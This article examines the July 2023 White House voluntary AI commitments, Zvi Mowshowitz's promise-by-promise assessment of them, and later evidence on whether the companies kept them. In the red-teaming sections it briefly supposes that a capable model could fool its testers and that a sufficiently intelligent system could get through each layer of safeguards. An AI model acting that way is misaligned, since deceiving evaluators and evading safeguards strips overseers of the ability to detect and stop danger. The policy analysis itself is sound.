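# Zvi Mowshowitz on the July 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

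## What did seven AI companies promise the White House in July 2023?

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about how they would test, protect and label their most advanced systems. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were established technology giants, while Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI were younger firms that specialised in AI. President Joe Biden's administration, which was also drafting an executive order on AI, presented the commitments as a first step toward binding rules.

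Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer, went through the promises one by one within days. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, centres on a long weekly update on AI, in which he typically quotes a source passage by passage and responds beneath each one. He fears that AI could kill everyone and judges policy largely by whether it lowers that risk. In *AI #22*, his update for that week, he called the commitments excellent news.

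The White House published a fact sheet for the public and the agreement itself. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy texts, preserves the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The agreement, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is three pages long and groups the eight promises under safety, security and trust. The fact sheet is looser and in places broader, so the details below come from the agreement unless the fact sheet is named.

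### Safety

Red-teaming means having people attack or probe a model to find dangerous abilities and failures. The companies promised to do this both with their own staff and with outsiders, for every major public release of a new model that the agreement covers. They would give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon;
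- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with the caveat that the same skills can serve defence;
- the effects of a model interacting with other systems and using tools, including the capacity to control physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The main worry about weapons and cyberattacks is that someone will use the model to do harm. Self-replication is a different worry because a model that can copy itself might become hard to contain even if nobody intends harm.

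The commitments are less clear about outside scrutiny than the press coverage suggested. The Associated Press reported, in a story PBS published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. The agreement's preamble does list external testing among the duties of AI companies. But the numbered promise commits each company only to build a red-teaming regime "drawing on independent domain experts", which leaves the company free to pick the experts, set their access and decide how long they get. That falls short of external evaluation in the stricter sense, where an outside body runs standardised tests on a model using its own methods.

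*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the agreement also doesn't tie red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. A company need not brief its senior leaders on the results before they decide. It is also unclear whether the outside experts would test the final model or an earlier version that further training might change. The companies did promise to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in public reports, and to fund research on how AI systems reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse.

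In the other safety promise, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They firmly committed only to setting up or joining a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats but is not required to, and the companies would engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate". On a strict reading, a company could arguably keep this promise by joining a forum and adopting its standards, without telling a rival or an official anything it had not already published.

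Ee and O'Brien reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI followed up five days after the announcement by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing best practices on advanced AI. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. Ee and O'Brien also thought the White House's public endorsement might ease researchers' worry that antitrust law could limit how far competing companies cooperate on safety.

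### Security

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. The companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of covered models as core intellectual property. They agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a suitably secure environment, and run a programme to detect insider threats that is as robust as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets. US officials had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models.

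This promise covers theft and leaks, but leaves open whether a company should publish weights on purpose, as Meta was already doing. The fact sheet comes closest to addressing this, with a line that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", but neither document gives a test for when the risks are too high. Ee and O'Brien counted this among the most notable omissions, but found it unsurprising because the seven companies disagreed about publishing weights.

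The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, in models after their release. They could offer bounties, contests or prizes for responsible disclosure, or add their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes for ordinary software.

### Trust

The companies promised to develop watermarking, provenance data or both for audio and visual content from covered systems. A watermark is a detectable signal in AI output that lets people identify it as AI-made. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the file was created and what created it. The companies also promised tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from a company's own system. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The commitment exempts content that nobody would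 mistake for reality and content designed to be recognisable as AI-made, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

The promise to help users know when content is AI-generated covers only audio and visual material, not text. The fact sheet says just "content", so someone who read only that would assume it included chatbot prose. A company could therefore keep this promise in full while its models produced unmarked fake reviews or political propaganda. Ee and O'Brien flagged written disinformation as a continuing national security concern, but did not know whether technical or political obstacles explained the gap. There were real technical obstacles. In the same issue in which he reviewed the commitments, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had just withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate.

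The timing of the watermarking promise is also loose. It applies to systems that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed", but it sets no deadline for that development. A company that took three years to develop its watermark would not have to watermark anything in the meantime.

Under the heading of trust the companies also agreed to publish a report with every significant new model that the agreement covers. The agreement calls these transparency reports; the usual name is system card, the report a company publishes with a model on its abilities, limits and safety tests. Each report should include:

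- the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible;
- the model's significant limitations;
- its effects on fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing.

The last two promises are much more general. One is to prioritise research on AI's societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, to empower the company's trust and safety teams, and to protect children. The other is to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and to support education about AI for students, workers and citizens.

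### Force, detail and duration

The agreement contains no penalty for breaking promises and names nobody to check whether companies keep them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score every signatory on its public record and called the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. Only the promise of public reports gives outsiders a regular way to see what a company has done.

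The companies were making the commitments "immediately", but the agreement sets no deadlines or numbers. It does not specify how many experts should probe a model, for how long, or what finding should count as alarming. To score the companies, Wang and colleagues had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of them separately answered each question for each company and disagreed about a quarter of the time. Ambiguous wording was a core reason. For example, protecting children could mean blocking the generation of abuse material or watching how young children use a chatbot. In OpenAI's announcement, however, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, described the commitments as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new AI laws. That description fits the bug bounties and insider-threat programmes reasonably well, but not "advancing privacy".

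The commitments have no expiry date. The companies "intend" them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but, according to Wang and colleagues, did not undo the voluntary commitments. The White House wrote in the agreement that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the commitments would make such laws more or less likely.

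### Which models the promises cover

The most important limit, stated near the top of the agreement, is that commitments mentioning particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry ...". The agreement's examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

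Five of the eight promises refer to models or systems "within scope" or "in scope", and so fall under this clause: red-teaming, protection of weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. The clause does not limit the promises on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's great challenges. This is a little perverse, because it narrows the most concrete promises but not the vaguest. A covered model had to be more powerful than any yet released, so on the day of the announcement these five promises applied to no model on the market, not even GPT-4.

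Meta's Llama 2 is an example. Meta released it on 18 July 2023, three days before the announcement, and published the weights for research and commercial use. It was a strong model for its time, ranked fourth of the 19 models that Epoch AI, a research group, tracked at its release (*Llama 2-70B*). But it was not at the frontier. Epoch AI's overall capability index puts it at 106, against 117 for Claude 2 and 122 for GPT-4. Meta's own researchers, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), reported in *Llama 2* "a large gap in performance" between their largest model and both GPT-4 and the large version of PaLM 2. Llama 2 scored 68.9 against GPT-4's 86.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 29.9 against 67.0 on HumanEval, a programming test.

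So even if Meta had released Llama 2 a week later, those five promises would not have applied to it, and the agreement would not have required Meta to red-team the model or publish a report on it. Meta did both anyway, and it held back one mid-sized version because, Touvron and colleagues wrote, there had not been enough time to red-team it.

A frontier-only rule makes sense because a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before is most likely to appear in a model stronger than any before it. But "current" is ambiguous. It could mean July 2023, which would eventually bring in almost every serious model, or the date of each new release, which would never cover a company that always trailed the leader slightly. The list of named models suggests the July 2023 reading but doesn't prove it. The agreement also provides no way to measure "overall more powerful". Llama 2 nearly matched the large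 PaLM 2 on a trivia test (85.0 against 86.1) but did much worse in mathematics. If two models with such uneven abilities were closer overall, neither would be clearly more powerful.

### The companies that joined later

On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House described the promises as "an important bridge to government action" in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

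The eight promises kept their headings, but the scope clause changed. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, promises about particular models apply to any generative model that surpasses the signatory's own "current most advanced model". The change matters most for companies behind the frontier, which might have gone years without releasing a model covered by the July wording. Llama 2 would probably have qualified under the September test, since it beat Llama 1 by about five points on MMLU. But Meta had signed the July text, and the September document contains no statement that it replaces the earlier one for the first seven companies. The September test also excludes any cheaper or smaller model that falls below the company's own best, however capable it is.

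The September text is softer in other respects. Companies need to consider the listed red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing are now subject to privacy law and existing contracts. The text now also recognises that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. Wang and colleagues thought this did not go far enough, because a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

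## What did Mowshowitz make of each promise?

In *AI #22* Mowshowitz quoted the fact sheet's version of each promise and wrote his judgment underneath. He said the agreement itself was worth reading but quoted it at length only on red-teaming, so some of his praise rests on the fact sheet's broader wording. He didn't discuss the scope clause, which limits five of the eight promises to models stronger than any released at the time. Jeremy Kahn began his Fortune column, *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge than meets…* (2023), with that clause, and pointed out that the pledges did nothing to stop people using existing models to write malware or misinformation.

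### Red-teaming and information sharing

Mowshowitz considered security testing, especially outside evaluation and red-teaming, part of any reasonable safety plan. He called this promise a great first step, though he thought it was several levels weaker than needed. The fact sheet gave him the impression that the tests would focus too much on mundane harms, his term for AI harms short of catastrophe, such as fraud, bias and loss of privacy.

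Mowshowitz was surprised and pleased that the agreement told companies to look for self-replication and the control of physical systems. He suggested that a better list of risks would add self-improvement, automated planning and manipulation, but he still thought the list was "pretty good".

Mowshowitz didn't think red-teaming could show that a very powerful model was safe. Later in the same issue he called it "helpful but insufficient", agreeing with David Krueger, an AI researcher who considered it the wrong way to gain assurance about systems that might pose an existential risk. Mowshowitz gave two reasons. A model capable enough to threaten humanity might also be able to fool its testers. And a model that seems harmless in testing might become dangerous later, when someone connects it to new tools or software that the testers didn't have. So a red team learns much less from finding nothing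 than from finding a dangerous ability, and the more capable the model, the weaker the evidence of safety from finding nothing.

Mowshowitz called the promise to share information "unambiguously good" and said its details were good too, without giving reasons. This looks generous, because the line he quoted from the fact sheet commits the companies to sharing information with each other, governments, civil society and academics, which is more than the agreement requires. He was warier of the new Frontier Model Forum, whose announcement he found hard to distinguish from cheap talk.

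### Model weights and reports of weaknesses

Mowshowitz wrote "Do not sleep on this" of the promise to protect model weights. He noted that it contained no numbers or other hard details. Elsewhere in the issue, he strongly agreed with a more specific proposal from Anthropic that developers design their most important AI infrastructure to require more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, as operators of other critical systems already do. He thought such measures were necessary but not sufficient.

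He also welcomed the fact sheet's line about releasing model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. He thought it laid the groundwork for later barring companies from releasing weights at all, and he singled out Meta ("Meta we are looking at you").

Mowshowitz objected to open weights because nobody can take them back once they are published. If a published model could form the core of a dangerous system, someone might build that system years later, and the original developer could do nothing about it. He didn't think Llama 2 was such a model, and worried about it mostly because it set a bad precedent, would enable other work and would help an ecosystem grow around open models. He would start to worry more about models above roughly "4.5 on the GPT-scale", meaning somewhat stronger than GPT-4. Below that level he expected wider access to do more good than harm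 for a while, and his main specific concern was misuse for synthetic biology.

Kahn singled out the same promise and asked Meta how it fitted with the company's support for open release. A spokesperson replied that open release spreads the benefits of AI and lets a wide community find and fix vulnerabilities. Meta had also tested Llama 2 with its own experts and "select external partners". Kahn expected the company to keep publishing weights and to argue that it had considered the risks. But anyone with the weights can adjust them to remove the safeguards, so he concluded that the Biden administration had not yet come to terms with the problem.

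Kahn described what the companies had agreed to, while Mowshowitz guessed what the government might do next, so both could be right. But the agreement itself gave Mowshowitz's hope little support, because the line he relied on appears only in the fact sheet.

Mowshowitz also welcomed the promise to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. He argued that companies can easily neglect this work without ever deciding to, and that putting it on a checklist for which they answer to the White House makes neglect less likely. This was his answer to the objection that companies would want such reports anyway, and that a company that didn't want them would not do more because of the promise. The argument is one of his better ones because it doesn't depend on penalties. Although the agreement names nobody to check compliance, a reminder can help a company that means well but forgets. It would do little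 about a company that had decided not to bother.

### Watermarks and training data

Mowshowitz thought the world would be better off if most AI content carried a watermark. He supported watermarks because they would reduce mundane harms such as fraud and give the companies practice in cooperating, and because the companies might learn something useful for safety. He didn't expect watermarks to protect anyone directly from extinction.

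Mowshowitz's only worry about watermarks was that AI companies might use them to keep AI-made material out of their training data, which would help them build more capable models. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. A growing share of that text comes from other models, and training on it can make a new model worse. In the extreme case, called model collapse, each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, and the rarer features of the original data disappear. Filtering out AI-made material avoids some of this damage. That is ordinarily a benefit, but Mowshowitz also sees it as a danger because he thinks more capable models could kill everyone.

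OpenAI had already done this kind of filtering without watermarks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, described training Whisper, a system that turns speech into text, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of the transcripts came from older speech-recognition software. Earlier research had found that mixing human and machine-made data could significantly impair translation systems, so the team looked for signs of machine transcription. A transcript entirely in capitals, or one that never used a comma, was unlikely to have been written by a person. When the team later inspected the data by hand, they found more low-quality machine-made captions that these rules had missed. A reliable watermark in the older software's output would have made machine transcripts much easier to identify.

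Some researchers developing watermarks had this use in mind. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, wrote six months before the White House announcement that synthetic data is often inferior to human work and that developers must detect and exclude it before training. Their watermark works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time:

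1. Before the model picks a token, a program uses the previous token to sort the whole vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. The program raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often than chance would suggest.
3. Anyone who knows the sorting rule can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a piece of text.

In one example of 36 tokens, a human writer would have used about 9 green tokens, but the watermarked text contained 28. The odds of that happening by chance are about 6 in 100 trillion.

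A detector like this would suit a company that wants to remove AI-generated text from a training set. It doesn't need to run the language model, so it takes little compute, even on large collections. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, with a threshold that should wrongly flag only about 3 human passages in 100,000, so the company would lose almost none of its human text. The detector would still miss the output of any model without a watermark.

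The July 2023 promise, however, does not cover text, the main training material for language models, so it gave companies no new way to filter text. Mowshowitz was responding to the fact sheet's looser wording and may have assumed that text was included. His worry applies better to systems that learn from images, video or sound, because a rival with access to the promised tools for checking where content came from could use them to filter its training data.

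Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) write in *Language Generation with Replay* that reliable filtering at scale is hard. They list data cleaning and watermarking among the ways developers guard against model collapse, and note that researchers still debate how far the effect goes and whether it is inevitable. Their own contribution is a mathematical study of a game in which a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. In their version, an adversary can mix the generator's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, into the examples.

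This makes the game impossible to win for some collections of candidate languages that a generator could otherwise handle. But Racca and colleagues also found a method that eventually succeeds for any collection that can be written out as a list, even an infinite one. One step is to discard every example that the generator might have produced itself. That supports Mowshowitz's premise that recognising AI-made material is useful in training. However, the game is much simpler than the web, where people edit and paraphrase AI text and many different models produce it.

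Mowshowitz spent two sentences on the worry and accepted it as a trade-off that people would have to live with. That seems reasonable because the promise left out text. The trade-off would be harder to judge if a later rule also required watermarks on text, since that would both protect people more from deception and help developers more.

### Public reports, societal risks and great challenges

Mowshowitz and Kahn agreed that the companies were mostly doing the promised public reporting already. Kahn treated this as a reason to discount the promise. Mowshowitz called the promise "pure upside", because companies would now be expected to keep reporting. He predicted that they would release more specialised systems and would be tempted to report less about them. But the scope clause weakens this argument, because it covers only systems "overall more powerful" than the frontier. A specialised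 system could be excellent at one task without meeting that condition, and the agreement would then require no report on it.

Mowshowitz noticed that the reporting promise didn't mention extinction risk, but he didn't object. He argued that a company that knew its model carried such a risk shouldn't release it in the first place.

The same omission of extinction risk bothered him more in the promise to prioritise research on societal risks. He complained that the wording was about "discrimination and bias and privacy shibboleths" and asked what this research would take priority over. He had no objection to putting it ahead of sales or of making models more capable, but thought it would be bad if it displaced research on keeping everyone alive. He said he valued work on the other harms too, but called it a step in the wrong direction to emphasise them without even mentioning extinction.

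Two of his views from elsewhere in *AI #22* help explain this mixed reaction. He thought most measures against future harms also help with present ones, and he rejected the idea that people have a small, fixed amount of attention for AI concerns, so that worrying about future catastrophe must distract them from present harms. He also thought the usual focus on algorithmic discrimination was misplaced, because he expected AI to reduce discrimination overall, partly by making it easier to assign blame for unfair outcomes.

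His complaint was fair about extinction, which the promise doesn't mention. But he overlooked that, under the same heading, the White House agreement commits the companies to "advancing AI safety research". That phrase is vague enough that a company could satisfy it with work on bias alone, though it does leave room for the research he wanted.

Mowshowitz dismissed the last promise, to use AI on society's greatest challenges, as empty talk. He said it did not commit OpenAI to curing cancer or solving climate change. In his view, the companies would do such things anyway if they could do them safely, and if they couldn't, a promise wouldn't help. He thought the passage mainly showed what the White House considered the biggest challenges, and said there were better lists and far worse ones.

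### The tally and what was missing

Mowshowitz counted six very good promises, one "with a slightly worrisome emphasis" and one that was cheap talk. He saw nothing counterproductive or wasteful in them, which he called an amazing batting average "for a government announcement".

In the same issue, Mowshowitz went through the AI bills then before Congress and found little relevant to the dangers he cared about. Many would only commission reports, appoint advisers or require training for officials. He called a bill to create a cabinet-level task force on the government's own use of AI "plausibly anti-helpful", partly because it never mentioned extinction. An agreement for companies to test for self-replication stood out by comparison.

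Mowshowitz did not think the commitments were enough. In his view, the country was still far from limiting computing power or taking any other step that "could be sufficient to keep us alive". Training a more capable model generally takes more computing power, so a limit could stop a developer from building a dangerous model. The July 2023 commitments set no such limit, and a company can keep all eight while training a model of any size.

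This fits what Mowshowitz wrote in the same issue about combining many imperfect safeguards, which people often compare to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes don't line up. He agreed this was the best approach available while every method has flaws. He thought extra layers might expose a problem in time for someone to shut a system down, but he expected a sufficiently intelligent system to get through each layer in turn.

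The White House had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments. Mowshowitz called this a great start on international cooperation, but he saw China's absence as a gap. Russia was also absent, which he considered less urgent and harder to fix.

Mowshowitz also passed on a request from Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who works on AI risk. Ladish, too, thought the agreement was a great start with many good details. He particularly wanted the companies to commit in advance to a sensible response if red teams found an ability that threatened human existence. As Ee and O'Brien had noticed, the agreement doesn't connect test results to any decision, so a company could find such an ability, describe it in a public report and release the model anyway. An advance commitment might require it to withhold the model, stop training or alert the government. The company would also be deciding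 before it had a finished product and a strong financial reason to dismiss the finding. But the commitment would take effect only if the red team found the ability, and Mowshowitz doubted that testers could reliably find it in the most dangerous models.

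## Did the companies keep their promises?

As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have mostly done what they literally agreed to do on information sharing, watermarking and outside testing. But they agreed to less than many people assumed, so even the most criticised episodes are hard to call breaches. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's conduct in 2024, but over matters that the July 2023 commitments didn't cover.

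### Information sharing

The Frontier Model Forum is the companies' best evidence that they kept this promise. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether its launch announcement in July 2023 was more than talk, but he wrote in *AI #22* that the Forum was shaped at least somewhat "like exactly what we need". He thought its focus on frontier models was excellent. But the founders' plan for running it was essentially an advisory board, a charter, a working group and an executive board, which he said would describe almost any such organisation. It also worried him that the announcement never mentioned extinction.

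The members took 20 months to agree on terms for sharing information. Amazon and Meta had joined by then, in May 2024, but Inflection never did. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, lists what the agreement covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- attempts to break into models or tamper with them;
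- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

Sharing is voluntary and was then open only to members. Before the agreement, the Forum arranged a few smaller exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all these kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. This is progress from a charter and an advisory board. But the update doesn't specify which companies shared information or how much, and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't check. The Forum also planned a trial with non-member developers.

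The companies have less to show for sharing with governments. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that many developers had their own voluntary channels to the US government. He wanted Congress to strengthen these channels rather than build new ones. But Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also said policymakers had been relatively unaware of how quickly AI's hacking abilities were growing, although the trend had been visible for years. The companies had promised three years earlier to work toward telling governments about dangerous capabilities. His testimony suggests that this information wasn't reaching policymakers, though it doesn't show that the companies hid anything, since much of the evidence was public.

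Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share, which was evidently still a worry despite the White House's endorsement in 2023.

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024, splitting this promise into four questions. All 16 counted as having joined a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed memoranda that gave the institute direct access to their models. The average pass rate across the four questions was about 53%.

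Even this assessment may be generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for sharing information about risks largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's members didn't sign their information-sharing agreement until three months after the audit's cut-off date.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google, also founders of the Forum, to create another body to set standards for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers and investment firms. That organisation can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google,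 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Forum was already supposed to support shared standards, so the new plan suggests that these three companies don't think the Forum is enough.

### Watermarking

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermarking tool to detect ChatGPT's writing and had held it back for about a year. The tool was reportedly 99.9% effective, and unlike the detector OpenAI withdrew in July 2023, it relied on a watermark. OpenAI had found that the tool would put off nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users.

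Mowshowitz called that figure "pretty damn good" in *AI #76* and hinted that loyal users objected because many of them were passing off ChatGPT's work as their own. He had been joking about calling the company "Openly Evil AI", and thought that withholding such a tool because it would hurt business partly justified the joke.

The figure doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly flag human writing, how long a passage it needs, or how well it works on edited text. A school could hardly use a detector that caught 999 of every 1,000 AI-written essays if it also flagged one honest student in 50. One reader replied to Mowshowitz that people could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. That is a better reason for OpenAI to hesitate than the one Mowshowitz criticised, although the tool would still catch students who didn't take that step.

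OpenAI didn't break a promise by withholding the tool, because the watermarking commitment doesn't cover text. Mowshowitz didn't claim otherwise, and he didn't mention the July 2023 commitments when he discussed the tool. But someone who had read only the fact sheet's looser wording could reasonably think OpenAI had broken its promise.

OpenAI had its text watermark by about August 2023, before it released GPT-4o, a new flagship model, in May 2024. Without the exception for text, the agreement would probably have required OpenAI to watermark what GPT-4o wrote.

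The companies nevertheless scored best on the watermarking promise, at 92.2% in the audit. Wang and colleagues gave 14 companies full marks, including OpenAI, and gave Apple zero. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they passed without doing anything. The other eight still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other promise. Six of those eight help lead the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets a standard for provenance data.

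### External testing

By 2024 most leading developers said they had involved outside experts in red-teaming, as promised. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in May 2024 that this could not replace external evaluation. In a typical red-teaming exercise, a company gives several specialists, such as biologists, about ten hours each to try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model however they like. An external evaluation uses partly automated tests that a specialist team may have spent 10,000 hours developing.

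The difference matters most when testers find nothing. A biologist who fails to get dangerous help from a chatbot in an afternoon may be bad at prompting it. Stein-Perlman also wanted evaluators to have more access than ordinary users, including permission to train the model further and a version without safety training. If they still couldn't find a dangerous ability, users probably couldn't either.

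He found very little testing of this sort. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. The only recent case he found was Google DeepMind, which had apparently let the UK's AI Safety Institute test its Gemini models before release. DeepMind shared only versions with safety training and didn't let the testers train them further. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would say more later that year, but Stein-Perlman didn't think it ever had.

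None of this broke the July 2023 promise, which asks only for red-teaming, although Mowshowitz had treated the two together when he praised it.

#### The GPT-4o tests

The clearest accusation of a broken promise came in July 2024. The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

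A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests admitted that the timing had been squeezed, but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had hired human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the team member told the Post. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments and had held back some audio and video features for more safety work.

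The process that staff had rushed was OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for catastrophic risks, although the Post opened its story with the company's promise to the White House. OpenAI tested the model before release and used outsiders, and the July 2023 commitments set no minimum time for testing. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a breach, but it suggests that a company can meet the commitments with testing that its own safety staff consider inadequate. The fallback plan deserves some credit because it tied the test results to the release decision, which the White House agreement doesn't do.

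In the introduction to that week's update, *AI #73: Openly Evil AI*, Mowshowitz attacked OpenAI over a different matter. Whistleblowers had told the US securities regulator that OpenAI's contracts required staff to get permission before giving information to regulators and to give up any reward for doing so. He thought the complaint was probably accurate and that such terms were illegal. He didn't connect the complaint with the July 2023 commitments there.

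The Post's sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, and without them the public wouldn't have known how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o. If contracts discourage staff from talking even to regulators, outsiders are unlikely to find out whether a company is keeping its promises.

#### Government testing in 2026

Governments now do some of the testing that Stein-Perlman found missing. Meserole cited a Guardian report from May 2026 that the US government and technology companies had agreed that officials would review models for national security risks before public release. He described the government's arrangements with developers, including those with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, builds simulated computer networks to test how well models can hack. Meserole told the subcommittee that a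 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had recently completed a complex one.

Government testing goes further than the July 2023 promise, because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on experts the company picks. It also avoids a conflict of interest that Mowshowitz warned about in *AI #22*. He didn't want AI companies to fund the organisations that evaluate their models, and compared this to credit rating agencies, which are paid by the firms whose products they rate and helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by rating those products too favourably. He preferred AI companies to fund research into how models work and leave evaluators to other donors. The Frontier Model Forum, which its members support, has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, so his concern still applies to some private testing. But government testing is voluntary, so a company can release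 a model without it.

### Scoring all sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check all eight promises. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

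| July 2023 signatory | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Inflection | 36.7% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than about 21%. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme for detecting insider threats.

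These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reports, commits companies to publishing anything. A company could guard its weights extremely well and still score zero because it didn't disclose how, and there are good security reasons not to. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought most companies could disclose more without risk, since for each question about weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it.

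A company can also score better than it deserves. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that fitted a promise, even if the company undermined that promise in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also ignored leaks and news reports, so the Post's story about GPT-4o could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

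Disclosure is a better guide to conduct on the promise to encourage reports of weaknesses, because a bounty is useless if nobody knows about it. The average score on this promise was 34.4%, and half of the companies scored zero. This weakens Mowshowitz's argument that putting such work on a checklist would stop companies from neglecting it. The results on public reporting were mixed. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. But even OpenAI missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses, two things Mowshowitz had thought the companies were mostly reporting already.

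Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions in July 2024, when she asked the original seven companies what they had done in the first year. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and letting outsiders report weaknesses. The agreement between the two reviews is somewhat reassuring, but both relied heavily on what companies said about themselves. Neither could show what the companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report after six months saying what they had changed.

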